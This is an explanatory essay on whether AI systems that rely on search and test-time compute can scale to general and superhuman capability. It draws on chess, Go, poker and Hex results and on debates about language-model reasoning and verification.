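# Can AI systems that rely on search scale to general and superhuman capability?

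## What search means in AI, and the argument about it

In artificial intelligence, search means evaluating several possible moves, steps or answers before choosing one. This is different from searching the web. A chess program searches when it plays out thousands of continuations before it moves a piece. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, searches when it drafts several solutions to a problem and submits the one that passes a test.

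Developers can make an AI system more capable by training it more, with a larger network and more data, or by letting the trained system compute for longer on each problem without changing it. The second method, called "inference scaling", moved to the centre of debate about language models in 2024. That December, *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl, 2024) examined a popular story that inference scaling had replaced the building of ever larger models. Developers also kept building larger models, so this story was too simple. It also left open whether longer computing can lead only to systems that beat experts at certain tasks, or to systems that outperform people at most intellectual work.

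### One chess puzzle, solved three ways

In a chess puzzle where White must force checkmate in four moves, the solution takes seven turns (four for White, three for Black). A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a program that tried everything would have to check about 30⁷, or 22 billion, lines of play.

A trained system has a better guide, its *policy*, which proposes moves and gives each a probability. Suppose the policy gives 50% to an obvious capture, 30% to a check and 1% to a queen sacrifice, and the sacrifice is the winning move. If the system immediately plays the move with the highest probability, it captures and misses the win. More computation can prevent this mistake, and there are three main ways to use it.

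The oldest method is a tree of continuations. The program tries several first moves in memory, then several replies to each, then several answers to those. It uses a *value function*, an estimate of how good a position is before the outcome is known, to help decide which branches to extend. If the program keeps only three moves at each turn, the 22 billion lines shrink to 3⁷, or 2,187. But with only three places at the first turn, a sacrifice to which the policy gives 1% may never enter the tree. Even if it does, a crude value function will rate it poorly because White has just lost a queen. More computation allows a wider and deeper tree, which makes the program less dependent on its initial estimates.

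A second way is to produce many separate answers. A language model can attempt the whole puzzle a thousand times independently, with some randomness in its choices so that the attempts differ. Picking out a good attempt then requires a *verifier*, which is anything that judges a finished answer. In chess, the rules can serve as the verifier. A complete solution fixes White's move after every reply, so only Black's three turns remain open, and a checker has to go through at most 30³ lines, or 27,000. That is about 800,000 times fewer than the full search for the solution. Mathematical proofs often have the same asymmetry. A proof can take years to find, but a computer can check it quickly once someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean. For a business plan, verification may mean asking another model for its opinion or waiting several years to see how the plan turns out.

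The third way is one long chain of reasoning. The model writes that the capture lets the king escape, drops that idea, turns to the check, drops that too, and arrives at the sacrifice. It explores all of these branches within a single text, without an outside program to manage them. Researchers call lengthening one attempt serial scaling, and adding separate attempts parallel scaling.

Whether exploration is built by hand or learned in training matters less than it may seem. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, without worked examples of reasoning to copy. The developers had to add a hand-designed reward before a model with 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) would lay out its reasoning in order and check its own work. A model with a trillion parameters learned to do such things without the extra reward.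 A "search-augmented system" can therefore mean a model plus a separate search program, or a model that has learned to explore within its own reasoning.

All three ways use *test-time compute*, often called inference compute, which is the computation done on a given problem after training has ended. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, counts multiple samples, longer deliberation, search over partial solutions, checking and reranking as test-time compute. It contrasts these with training compute, which grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. A developer trains a model once for all its later uses, whereas each new problem requires more test-time compute.

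### Tenfold steps

Discussions of computing power run in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and three a factor of a thousand. The unit is convenient because performance often rises with the *logarithm* of computation, which means that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the relation for language models as

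accuracy ≈ a · log(tokens) + b

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model generates, and a and b are numbers that researchers fit to the data. Suppose, with invented figures and logarithms to base ten, that a is 10 percentage points and b is 10. A model that writes 1,000 tokens per problem then scores 40%, one that writes 10,000 scores 50%, and one that writes 100,000 scores 60%. To reach 70% it needs a million tokens, a thousand times the original spending for 30 points. The line cannot continue for ever, if only because accuracy stops at 100%, and it can bend well before that. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, each kind of task has a token budget beyond which returns diminish sharply, and a model that goes on reasoning after the answer is obvious sometimes becomes less accurate.

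Much of the argument about search comes from two readings of this curve. Optimists see the rising stretch as a way to convert money into capability. Sceptics see that each further step costs ten times as much as the one before, and that at some point the gain is no longer worth the cost. Both describe the rising stretch correctly. Much of their disagreement could be settled by knowing the slope a, how many tenfold steps separate current performance from the performance that would matter, and whether the curve flattens before it gets there.

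### What "general" and "superhuman" mean

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a June 2024 forum post, describes general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, and to do so in novel situations. The post treats generality as a matter of degree and says that people are not fully general either. For example, hardly anyone could play seven-dimensional noughts and crosses in their head, even though its rules are simple. A system counts as general, then, if it can reason its way through most kinds of problem that people can, including kinds it was not specially trained for.

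That is hard to test, as the same post shows. It gave weight to a puzzle about rearranging coloured blocks, which the language models of the time handled poorly. Their scores fell almost to nothing when experimenters disguised the puzzle with unfamiliar words, though the post noted that some disguised versions would have baffled a human reader. The results fitted the view of François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC puzzles, that language models match patterns from their training and cannot solve new problems. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), published four months later by the same author, judged it considerably more likely that language models can reason generally. By then OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, had done much better on both versions of the puzzle. This result bears on the dispute about search because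 o1-preview differed from earlier models in computing for longer on each problem.

"Superhuman" has a narrow sense and a broad one. A system is superhuman in a domain if it reliably does better there than the best people, as chess programs have for many years. It is superhuman in the broad sense if it does better than experts at most intellectual work, including work that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a research programme or advising a government. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports a stricter standard from a 2023 survey, in which almost 3,000 AI researchers estimated when AI systems could do every job "better and more cheaply" than humans. Cost is better treated separately from capability, because a system that outperforms any scientist at a thousand times the salary is still superhuman, even if it is too expensive for anyone to use.

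A system that is capable in the narrow sense is not automatically capable in the broad one. A program can be unbeatable at chess but unable to draft a letter. Even a hundred such programs, each built for a different domain, would not make a system that can handle a domain outside those hundred.

### From Sutton's lesson to McLaughlin's

The case for optimism stems from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton claims that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, and by a large margin. He argues that the available computation hardly changes during a single research project, so researchers look for progress by building in their own knowledge of the problem. Over a somewhat longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the handcrafted ones. In one of his examples,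 the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on "massive, deep search", which Sutton recalls dismayed most researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen identifies search and learning as two methods that have made use of growing computation in this way.

Aidan McLaughlin took up the half about search in a 2024 essay, *AI Search: The Bitter-er Lesson*. He had worked on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and had watched its team train ever larger networks but still lose to Stockfish, a rival program with better search. He drew a parallel with language models, whose developers had also been building larger networks. He suggested that if these models could search, this might upend the scaling laws (the measured relations between a model's training and its performance)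 and make distant capabilities possible much sooner. He asked whether people could start automating AI research immediately, and whether a cure for cancer had to wait for a 2030 supercomputer.

McLaughlin's claim is stronger than Sutton's and does not follow from it. Sutton wrote about decades in which computation became cheaper, and about methods that improve as computation gets cheaper. McLaughlin's hope is about a given model at today's prices. A method can be the right one in the long run and still improve little with the next tenfold increase in computation. It is also unclear how well Sutton's lesson applies to language models. Slides by Rogers (2026) quote a September 2025 interview in which Sutton called language models a way of using massive computation and also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". A search built on such a model starts from what people have written, whereas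 Leela started with only the rules of chess.

### Four premises and their denials

To get from chess to general and superhuman capability, the argument needs four premises. Each has its own sceptics.

1. Search added a great deal of strength in games. The sceptic replies that learned judgment did most of the work, since a large network can play strong chess with no explicit search at all.
2. Language models gain in a similar way when they compute for longer. The sceptic replies that an argument in ordinary language has no list of legal moves and no dependable value function, so a model that explores further mostly repeats its own mistakes.
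3. The gains reach tasks that matter, including AI research. The sceptic replies that they stop where nobody can check the answers cheaply.
4. Someone can pay the price. The sceptic replies that the bill grows tenfold with each step and will outrun the value of the answers before capability becomes broad.

Some of these premises could hold while others fail. If only the first two hold, we get a growing collection of narrow superhuman systems that are useful in programming and mathematics but not for most of what a manager or a historian does. If the first three hold and the fourth fails, very capable systems exist but only for a few problems at a time. That would still be a large change, because some answers are worth an enormous amount. AI research is especially important to the third premise for a similar reason. If search can improve the methods people use to build AI systems, one expensive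 search could lower the cost of every later one.

Part of the second premise, that language models gain something from extra computation, now has wide support. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) cites a series of studies in which larger test-time budgets improved a model's output and let smaller models compete with larger ones. An early test used a tree much like the one in the chess puzzle. *ExACT* (2024) gave a language-model agent 234 tasks in the Classifieds environment and let it explore between 2 and 15 nodes (points at which the tree can branch) per search. With 15 nodes, its success rate was 66% higher, in relative terms, than that of an agent that acted step by step without a tree. But an improvement over a weak baseline is little evidence of strong performance. The premise also depends mainly on language models gaining "in a similar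 way" to chess programs, which kept improving through many tenfold increases in computation. The range from 2 to 15 nodes covers less than one tenfold increase.

McLaughlin himself later argued against the third premise. In November 2024 he published a follow-up, *The Problem with Reasoners*, about o1 and similar models. He said they had proved his earlier prediction that models could think for longer instead of growing larger. But he argued that they had learned to do this only where answers are easy to check, as with code that either runs or fails and exams that have answer keys, and that the skill does not carry over to other tasks. His evidence included OpenAI's own comparison, in which o1-preview did worse at personal writing than GPT-4o, a model that cost a sixth as much. He expected reasoning models to bring no improvement in tasks such as planning corporate strategy, writing a notable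 philosophy paper or commenting usefully on an essay. These results came from the first models of their kind, and a few scores on writing tests could not settle whether the limit was inherent in the approach or only reflected how new it was. The objection does not depend on those results, because people who want to reward good philosophy need some way to recognise philosophy better than their own, and McLaughlin admitted that he had no idea how to build one.

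AI research falls on both sides of this line. Anthropic built teams of agents based on its Claude models and had them work in parallel, each in an isolated environment, on a well-specified problem in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). It reported that the agents outperformed human researchers and concluded that automating this kind of work is already practical. In the same account, Anthropic leaves vaguer and riskier projects to people, because those most need human judgment. So the third premise holds for some AI research, but it is still disputed how much of the rest can be turned into problems with a score.

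*Search vs Training*, an unsigned page on the same site as McLaughlin's essay, acknowledges that training may well be a more efficient use of computation than search in general. If every user of ChatGPT wanted ten times more computation on every query, OpenAI might do better to train a model ten times larger. The page still favors search for its speed, because larger models are slow to train and with search "you don't have to wait". On this view, search is most useful for a small number of valuable problems that someone wants to solve soon, which fits research much better than everyday chat.

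### Search as a source of training data

So far the model has stayed fixed while the search around it grew. Developers can also train the next model on what search has found. In the chess puzzle, the policy gave the winning sacrifice a probability of 1%. Once a search has shown that the sacrifice wins, developers can train the policy to give that move a higher probability in similar positions. The improved policy then proposes better moves from the start, so a new search built on it reaches further, and developers can train the policy again on the results. Researchers call this cycle expert iteration.

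When a model is trained on the results of search, the heavy computation happens once, during training, and every later user benefits with no more compute than an ordinary answer takes. Search that needs too much compute for daily use can therefore still be worth running to produce training data. The model can also learn how to explore, as well as the answers that exploration found. In *ExACT*, a model trained on whole explorations gained more from extra test-time compute than one trained by plain imitation.

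The second route also offers a reply to McLaughlin's doubts about verification. A reader who posted extracts from his follow-up, under the title *the problem with reasoners by aidan mclaughin*, objected that the cycle needs only an evaluation slightly better than the model's first guess, not a perfect check. Training can then move the guesses towards the evaluation, so the next round starts from a better place. The reader left open whether this would be efficient enough to outpace training larger models. The evaluation must also keep its slight advantage in every round. If it favours confident prose over correct prose, many rounds of training will make the model sound very confident, whether or not it is correct.

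The second route may shorten the wait for better models, but it does not remove it. McLaughlin noted that a chess program can search for ten seconds or ten months on request, while the longest reasoning he had seen from o1 ran to about 10,000 tokens. OpenAI's researchers told him that more reinforcement learning would lengthen it. If so, he replied, people are "back to waiting for future models", and search has lost the advantage that made it attractive. The loss is only partial, since further training of an existing model can take much less time than building a larger one from scratch. The two routes therefore support different forecasts. The first implies a jump in capability as soon as someone pays for it, and the second implies faster progress from one model to the next.

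## Search in game-playing programs

Researchers can test the first premise directly, because a game program still plays after they switch off its search. They let the network choose moves alone, let the same network play with search, and compare the two on the Elo scale, the rating system that chess players use. A player who stands d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

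where a draw counts as half. A lead of 200 points means about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Ratings only compare players from the same pool, so 3,000 points in Go and 3,000 points in chess have nothing to do with each other.

### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

The clearest test comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that the company DeepMind built for Go, a game in which two players surround territory with stones on a 19×19 board. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described how the program learned from games against itself, starting with random moves. A single network takes in the position and produces both a policy and a value, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. To choose a move, the program builds a tree by Monte Carlo tree search. It repeats a cycle of four steps, called a simulation:

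1. *Select.* From the current position, the program follows moves down the tree, always taking the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. *Expand.* It adds this position to the tree, with a branch for every legal move.
3. *Evaluate.* It runs the network once on the new position, which gives a probability for each new branch and a value for the position as a whole.
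4. *Back up.* It carries the value back along the path to the start. For each move on the path it adds one to the visit count N and updates the average value Q, counted from the side of the player who makes that move.

The score in the first step is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

where P(a) is the probability that the policy gives to move a, and "total visits" counts the visits to all moves from the same position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Q(a) records how well the move has done so far. The other term is a bonus that favours moves the policy likes and the search has seldom tried.

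Take the chess puzzle again, in which the queen sacrifice wins. Set c to 1.5 and leave the other legal moves aside. After 100 simulations the figures might be these:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.50 | 70 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.50 × 10 / 71 = 0.106 | 0.206 |
| Check | 0.30 | 30 | 0.05 | 1.5 × 0.30 × 10 / 31 = 0.145 | 0.195 |
| Sacrifice | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 × 0.01 × 10 / 1 = 0.150 | 0.150 |

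The next simulation explores the capture. But the untried sacrifice's bonus keeps growing with the total number of visits, and after about 150 simulations the sacrifice has the highest score. A tree that keeps only the three moves with the highest policy probabilities might never include the sacrifice.

How soon the program tries the sacrifice again depends on the value function. Suppose the network rates the position after the sacrifice at −0.6, because White has just lost a queen. The sacrifice now has an average of −0.6 and half its former bonus. If the capture keeps its average of 0.10, the program will need about 9,000 simulations before it tries the sacrifice a second time. If the network had rated the position at +0.3, the program would have tried the sacrifice again immediately. This search therefore needs many more simulations to correct a bad value than a bad probability.

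When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds per move. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs that judged a position by playing quick, partly random games from it to the end. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 still relied partly on such games, but AlphaGo Zero did not use them.

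### Alpha-beta search in chess engines

Chess engines such as Stockfish instead use alpha-beta search, which follows continuations to a certain depth, evaluates the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. It saves effort by skipping branches that cannot change the decision. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps the game level for White, then considers another move and finds that the first reply it checks wins a rook for Black. White will not play that move whatever Black's other 29 replies do, so the engine skips them. In the best case, where the engine always happens to try the strongest move first, searching seven turns with 30 moves each requires evaluating about 840,000 final positions instead of 22 billion.

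In alpha-beta search, finding one good reply for Black immediately lowers the value of a White move, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages over many visits, so the value falls gradually. The drawback of alpha-beta search is that it examines far more positions, so it has to evaluate each one almost instantly. For decades, programmers wrote the evaluation rules by hand, based on features such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. AlphaGo Zero examines relatively few positions and gives each a slower, better-informed evaluation.

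### How many rating points search added

With five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing whichever move had the highest probability, reached 3,055. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000, which is too rare to measure directly. Silver and colleagues rated the version that beat the European champion in 2015 at 3,144 and the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739. *Truth from zero*, a blog post, put the full program more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Search therefore raised the network from below the level of the top professionals to far above it.

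Other results from the same tournament support the sceptic. The program that beat Lee Sedol also searched, and it ran on 48 of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Zero used four, yet it finished 1,446 points behind. Most of that difference must come from AlphaGo Zero's better network. When the researchers kept the search fixed and changed only the network's design, a newer type of layer added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The bare network's 3,055 points also depend partly on search, because the network learned by imitating the moves that search selected.

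*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. The players included AlphaZero, DeepMind's multi-game successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, the open-source program McLaughlin had worked on.

| Program | Policy alone | Value function alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
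| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A program that uses only its value function rates the position after each legal move and picks the move with the highest rating. Playing this way, Leela came within 52 points of AlphaZero with full search, which supports the sceptic's view that a better network can do much of what search does. But search added another 440 points to Leela, nearly as much as the 478 it added to AlphaZero, so the gains from search and learning in these programs were mostly additive.

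Search needs some existing ability to build on. Noam Brown, who built poker programs before he worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, made this point in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that a pigeon that thinks about chess for a thousand years will not get any better at it.

### What each doubling is worth

These ratings imply a rough gain for each doubling of computation. Going from one run of the network to 400 simulations takes between eight and nine doublings, so AlphaZero gained about 80 points per doubling in chess and Leela about 65. AlphaGo Zero's training speed suggests that it could run some 20,000 simulations in its five seconds. If so, it gained an average of about 150 points per doubling in Go.

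The gain shrinks as programs get stronger, which these averages do not show. It must shrink in chess because strong players draw so often. In its 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of only 100 rating points. Near the top, most games remain draws even when a program searches for longer. The gain can continue for longer in Go, because White receives 7.5 extra points in the final count and the half point rules out a tie. But the rating must still level off at some point, because a program that plays perfectly cannot improve.

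A program's strength also depends on how it divides its search time among moves. Ruoss and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish 16. One searched every legal move for 50 milliseconds, or about 1.5 seconds for a typical position. The other had 1.5 seconds for the whole position and could divide that time freely among the moves. The second version scored 2,935 and the first 2,711, a gain of 224 points for about the same total search time. Much of the value of search comes from quickly discarding unpromising moves.

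### Twenty seconds of thought in poker

In the early 2010s, research groups competed every year to build the best poker program. According to the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), this had become a contest to scale models. In 2015, Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University played a program called Claudico against four top professionals. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

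Brown noticed that the professionals took their time over hard decisions, while his program answered within about 10 milliseconds. He let a program think for 20 seconds per hand. According to TwinMind's *AI Won’t Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, a summary of his TED talk, this helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He had scaled his models up by a factor of 100 in three years of doctoral work, and at first he thought the result was a bug.

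The figure is Brown's own account from a talk, and his slides illustrate the value of planning with measurements from a medium-sized poker game, much smaller than the one professionals play. The comparison also depends on how poker programs worked at the time. They computed a strategy in advance for the entire game, which has so many situations that programmers had to lump similar hands and bets together. A program that searches during play only has to handle the current situation, and it can do so in full detail. The factor of 100,000 therefore largely reflects the computation wasted on refining a strategy for the whole game when the program needs it for one situation. A neural network that applies what it learned from one position to the next wastes much less, and Andy Jones found a far more modest trade between training and search in his 2021 experiments with the board game Hex.

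Hidden cards also make search harder to do correctly. A chess program can analyse a position without knowing how the players reached it, but in poker, how often you should bluff on the last card depends on which hands you would have played differently earlier. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) showed how to solve the rest of a hand during play while keeping the solution consistent with the strategy for the whole game. Repeating this as the hand went on left an opponent less to exploit each time.

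Brown and Sandholm put this into practice in their program Libratus. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how the program computes a rough "blueprint" for the whole game in advance, then works out a finer solution in real time once a hand reaches its later stages. In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. That was almost 24 big blinds per 100 hands better than Claudico's result. The whole gain can't be credited to search, because two of the four opponents had changed and there had been two years of other improvements.

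*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) reports how far this kind of search repaired a flawed strategy for Leduc Hold'em, a tiny version of poker. The strategy was based on a crude simplification of the game, and its exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent could win from it, started at 0.382 chips per hand. Re-solving the later part of the hand reduced this to 0.33 within 200 rounds of calculation, and to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000. Well over half of the weakness remained. The search only reworked the end of the hand, so it didn't correct mistakes in the early part.

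Better methods then greatly reduced the computation that search required. Libratus needed about $100,000 worth of computation for its blueprint and 1,200 processor cores during play. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* describes a program that looks only a limited distance ahead and considers several ways the opponent might play from there. Running on an ordinary four-core processor, it beat two earlier top programs. In 2019, Pluribus defeated professionals at six-player poker. It cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28 cores. Anyone projecting future search costs from today's trend should expect some sudden drops like these.

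### Stockfish against Leela

Leela overtook Stockfish in 2019 but then lost the title again, which McLaughlin attributed to Stockfish's better search. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Stockfish adopted its own neural network in 2020. The network, known as NNUE, is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and it is fast because a single move changes only a few of its inputs. Ruoss and colleagues explain that it learned from the position values of an earlier Stockfish that still used human chess rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls Stockfish 17 the strongest engine of its time and describes it as classical search with neural support. Stockfish's lead since 2020 therefore comes from both fast search and learned evaluation. Separating their effects would require giving both engines the same evaluation, but each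 evaluation is built for its own kind of search. Stockfish would run far more slowly with Leela's network, and Stockfish's small network would be a poor guide for a search of a few hundred positions.

A larger network can correctly judge some positions that deeper search cannot, such as fortresses, in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. An engine that looks 30 moves ahead is still a rook up at the end of its search, so it evaluates the position as winning. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), written by members of the Leela team, gives an example of a fortress in which their 240-million-parameter network finds the only move that holds the draw and correctly evaluates the position as drawn.

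### Strong chess without explicit search

The sceptic's main evidence is the study by Ruoss and colleagues. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 search each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15 billion evaluations. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these evaluations from the position alone. During a game, the network rates each legal move once and plays the one with the highest rating.

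The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports a similar result and credits it to a better way of training the network on the engine's evaluations.

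Puzzle results overstate the network's playing strength, though, because each puzzle has a single winning line, while in a full game one bad move among forty good ones can lose the game. In the tournament the network was rated 2,299, well behind AlphaZero with search (2,470) and the Stockfish version whose judgments it had learned (2,711). It had the same rating against other programs on Lichess, but reached 2,895 against humans. The gap may come partly from differences between the two groups of players and partly from tactical mistakes that programs exploit more reliably.

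The network also had trouble finishing games. When several moves were all winning, it rated them about equally and could switch from one plan to another until it no longer had a winning position. The researchers got around this by letting Stockfish, which uses search, choose the move whenever the five best moves all looked certain to win, so the system still relied on a little search.

Most importantly, the network still depended on search, which Stockfish had done beforehand over 8,864 days of computing time. The study shows that a network can absorb much of what a search finds and reproduce it with little computation, but not that anyone could have reached this level without search. The researchers consider a network trained this way unlikely to do much better than the engine it learned from. A larger network might still come closer to that engine. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters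 added 234 points, and then doubling the size added 40.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network may also look ahead without a separate search program. It processes a position in successive layers, and each layer could in principle compute one more step of a continuation. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. Networks with two or four layers solved about half of the puzzles, and those with eight or more solved about 80%. Adding layers beyond 16 brought no further gain.

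Researchers have found traces of such look-ahead in Leela's networks. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in positions with one clear best line, a simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a later 15-layer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100.

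This blurs the line between search and judgment, but a network with 15 layers still does the same amount of work on every position, whether the position is trivial or complicated. The system can do more work on harder positions only if it has an outer loop or a model that writes out its reasoning. One example is the ladder in Go, a long chain of forced moves that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn early to follow a ladder move by move, but AlphaGo Zero mastered it only late in training, long after it had learned much subtler ideas.

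Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero programs of different sizes for several board games, always with 300 search steps per move. In Connect Four, the networks judged early positions best, because these come up most often in training. An alpha-beta program takes longest to solve these same positions, because so much of the game remains. Near the end of the game, the networks are less accurate, but exact search is quick. This helps to explain why combining a network with search works better than using either alone.

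Relying on larger networks instead can make a program weaker. In the same study, strength in checkers and in Oware, an African board game, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Many games in both end in the same few positions, and the larger networks became better at judging these unimportant endings and worse at judging the openings.

### How people found holes in superhuman Go programs

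A high rating measures play against ordinary opponents and is weak evidence of how a program will do against an opponent that looks for one particular weakness. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat it. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, and KataGo didn't detect that the ring was about to be captured until it was too late. Human players learned to use the same strategy.

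More search helped only partly. The attacking program still won most of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, thousands of times more than it needs to beat any professional. The worked example above suggests why. If the value function is badly wrong about a whole class of positions, nearly all of the simulations go to bad moves that look fine. Later training the network on such attacks stopped the known tricks, but newly trained attackers found others. This result is awkward for the argument about search because, even with exact rules and an enormous budget, search did not reliably make up for a blind spot in the network that guided it.

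### What games supply that most work does not

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it started with perfect knowledge of the rules, which is the most important item in Silver and colleagues' list of what the program was given. For any move, it could work out exactly which position would follow and which moves would then be legal. By contrast, someone considering cutting a product's price can only guess how customers and competitors will react, and each further step into the future rests on another guess.

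Simulated moves also take very little time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training, and 29 million in a later 40-day run. By contrast, a biologist whose experiment takes a month gets twelve results a year. Brown himself says slow experiments could hold AI systems back in drug discovery, where it takes a long time to find out whether a drug extends life.

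Every game of Go also ends with a final score that determines the winner, after at most 722 moves in AlphaGo Zero's version. Human players often stop before the borders are settled and agree on who owns which territory, but a program cannot do this in the middle of a simulation. The developers therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with stricter scoring rules that give a definite result for any final position. Nobody has found comparable rules for scoring a legal strategy or a philosophy paper.

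Two-player games have a further advantage. One side's gain is the other's equal loss, so a program can safely assume that its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. In Latent Space's interview, Brown explains that a program that plays itself under these conditions moves towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Outside such games, this assumption can be useless, because a negotiator who expects the worst from everyone will rarely reach an agreement.

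The methods have limits even within games. A player in two-player hold'em can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, and a program can consider all of them. In Stratego, where each side hides the identity of 40 pieces, Brown puts the number of possibilities near 40 factorial, a number with 48 digits, and says that the poker methods break down. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he recalls that learning from scratch, which had worked well in Go, did not work very well in the video game StarCraft, probably because StarCraft offers so many possible actions at every moment. In an interview with Imbue before reasoning models arrived, he called the use of extra computation in poker and Go "relatively domain specific" and said he thought whoever found a general way to do it would see huge gains.

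## How much training compute search can replace

Measurements in the board game Hex and in language models show that search replaces far less training there than it did in Brown's poker program. If the poker result held everywhere, developers could skip several generations of models. The measurements also show where search can no longer substitute for training.

### Curves of equal performance

A lightly trained model that searches for a long time can perform as well as a heavily trained model that answers immediately. On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and test-time compute per problem on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, the combinations that give the same performance form a curve. The slope of this curve gives the *exchange rate*, which is how many times more test-time compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

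The rate depends on how much each kind of compute adds. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds A points to a score, and a tenfold increase in test-time compute adds B points, then

exchange rate = 10^(A/B)

Suppose, with invented figures, that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a system's score. If each tenfold increase in search compute also adds 10 points, replacing one tenfold increase in training takes 10 times as much search. If it adds only 5 points, the replacement takes 100 times as much search, and if it adds 2, it takes 100,000 times as much. Even a modest flattening of the search curve therefore greatly increases the search needed, and once the curve is flat, no amount of search can make up for less training.

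The curve showing which combinations of training and test-time compute give equal performance is roughly L-shaped, because the trade-off stops at both ends. A system must run its network at least once, so at one end extra training no longer saves test-time compute. At the other end, more search no longer helps, so it can't make up for a further cut in training.

### Ten times the training for fifteen times the search

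Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training compute search can replace in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and its board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the depth and width of the networks and the length of training. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other, 1,024 games per pair. He anchored the ratings to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

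Strength rose smoothly with training. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute should score about 70%. Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it to a game in which the number of random draws each player gets is proportional to its compute and the highest draw wins. The player with twice the compute also wins two thirds of the time in that game, though he says the match may be a coincidence. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board should need about 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

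Jones trained all the models with a search tree of 64 nodes, then tested them on the 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in test-time compute, until the tree had shrunk to a single node.

Jones had expected search at test time to need much less compute than training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up. The compute for a single move is so small compared with a whole training run that it remains small even when multiplied by 15.

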